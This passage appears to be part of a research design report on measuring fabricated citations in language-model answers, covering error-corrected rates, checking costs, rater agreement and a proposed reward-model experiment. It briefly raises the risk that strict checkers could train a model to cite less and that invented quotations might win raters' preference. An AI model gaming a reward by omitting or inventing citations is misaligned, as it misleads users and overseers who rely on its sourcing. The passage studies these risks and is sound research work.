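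A checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might flag 12% of citations without the protocol and 6% with it. The flags have halved, but correcting for the checker's errors gives true fabrication rates of 8.2% and 1.2%, a sevenfold fall. The uncorrected comparison understates the improvement because the checker flags about 5% of citations even when all of them are real.

The sevenfold figure is fragile, however, because it depends heavily on the exact specificity:

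| Specificity | True rate before | True rate after | Fall in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 7.0 | 4 |
| 95% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 7.1 | 7 |
| 94% | 7.1% | 0% | 7.1 | Undefined |

At 93%, the second rate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the checker flags fewer items than its false-alarm rate predicts. The fall in percentage points barely changes, so the team should report the fall rather than the ratio.

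Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 citations already known to be genuine. Having people open every flagged citation is usually less work. With 1,250 citations per condition, they would open 150 in one condition and 75 in the other. This removes the false alarms, so the team only has to correct for the invented citations that the checker missed.

The error rates must also be measured on the same kind of material as is being checked. GPT-5.2 raised many false alarms on real manuscripts but none on the test set built by Shi and colleagues. With the test-set error rates, the formula would give an estimate of about 56% for real manuscripts when the true rate is 10%.

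Some checkers are too inaccurate for their results to be corrected. On the same test set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% of altered references but passed only 6% of genuine ones. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.05, so a one-percentage-point change in the flag rate moves the corrected estimate by about 19 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the checker's error rates are the same for each.

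That assumption can fail between the conditions of a single study. Naboulsi first checked citations against databases, and this method wrongly counted some as real. More of the answers to prompts that requested citations were exposed to this error. Compared with asking for a longer answer, asking for citations had an effect of 12.6 points before Naboulsi corrected these errors and 28.4 points afterwards. Naboulsi's second checker, a language model that searched the web, became worse at finding real works during the study. A team should therefore measure error rates in each condition and check answers from all conditions in mixed order, so that any such decline affects them equally.

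The confidence interval should reflect both the clustering of claims within answers and the uncertainty about the checker's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both by redrawing whole papers at random 10,000 times, redrawing the checker's sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculating the corrected rate. A citation trial can do the same, redrawing whole answers instead of papers.

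### What the checking costs

Checking that a reference exists is cheap. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares tools for checking references, rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per reference and a single call to a language model costs a few cents. Models that search in several steps cost two to five times more than a single call, without a proportional gain in accuracy. Checking 3,750 citations, enough for all three conditions, would cost about $110 at three cents each.

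Automated support checks take longer because the program has to obtain the sources. *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 634 seconds per scientific manuscript, or roughly ten seconds per claim, since the typical manuscript had about 60 claims. Retrieving the references took most of that time.

More expensive models aren't reliably better at checking whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models whose cost per decision varied 49-fold. The third-cheapest was best at judging whether a source was relevant, and no model was clearly best at judging whether it supported the claim. The models wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of supporting citations. At those rates, if 20% of claims were actually unsupported, the models would report between about 34% and 58% as unsupported, even if they made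 no other mistakes. The test used a single report with many planted errors, so the rates may differ on ordinary answers.

Leung and colleagues warn that such strict checkers could teach a model to cite less, though they didn't train one. This is another reason to record omissions.

The main resource needed is human time. Published figures for how long a person takes to check one citation are hard to find. Rashkin and colleagues give the nearest ones, 73 seconds per conversational answer and 264 seconds per news summary. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people took 1.04 to 1.44 minutes per record, but they were choosing papers for a literature review rather than checking citations.

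If three people judge each of the 3,750 claims and take 73 seconds each time, the work takes 228 hours. At the $15 to $20 an hour that *VeriTrail* (2025) reports for its annotators, that would cost $3,400 to $4,600. At 264 seconds per claim, it would cost $12,400 to $16,500. Checking whether the claims are true would cost more, because experts have to do their own research.

### How far raters agree

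Two people judging the same citation often disagree. When Liu and colleagues had several people rate the same 250 answers, pairs of raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement and 86% of the time on how useful the answer seemed.

Experts also disagree when they label citations. In *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three information scientists labelled 1,444 citations from published articles after several rounds of practice and guideline revisions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75.

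Random rater errors make a protocol's effect look smaller. If each rater independently misjudges 10% of citations, two raters will agree 82% of the time, the same agreement rate as in the study by Liu and colleagues. A true difference of 10 percentage points between conditions would then be measured as 8 points. Taking the majority judgment of three raters would cut the error rate to 2.8%, and the same difference would be measured as 9.4 points.

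Majority voting helps less when a citation is hard for everyone, because raters then tend to make the same mistake. *VeriTrail* asked annotators to mark the claims they were unsure about, and chance-corrected agreement dropped to 0.38 on claims that at least one annotator had marked. A trial should also have raters mark the claims they are unsure about, and report its results with and without those claims.

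### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have randomly assigned raters to see checked or unchecked evidence and then trained a model on each set of ratings. Several come close. Menick and colleagues varied the evidence shown to raters but didn't train a model on each set of ratings. Naboulsi varied the prompt but not the reward. Shao and colleagues dropped the citation reward only after their model had learned from it.

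*Veri-R1* (2025) compares rewards more cleanly, by training a small model to fact-check claims with and without a reward for selecting the right evidence. The model kept getting better at choosing evidence with the reward, but didn't sustain that improvement without it. However, the reward was based on comparing the model's choices with a known list of correct evidence, so the result doesn't show what the model would have learned from human raters.

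A team could fill this gap by having two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, with only one group seeing the results of checks. It could then train a model on each group's ratings. Any difference between the models beyond the usual variation between training runs would come from the ratings. Some pairs should have an invented quotation that fits the claim perfectly in one answer and a real quotation that fits it less well in the other, because checks ought to change the rater's choice in these cases.

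Such a study would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it. GopherCite's reward model was trained on about 27,000 human comparisons, so two sets of that size would require about 55,000. At an assumed four minutes per comparison and the same hourly pay, the ratings would cost between $55,000 and $73,000, not including the cost of training.
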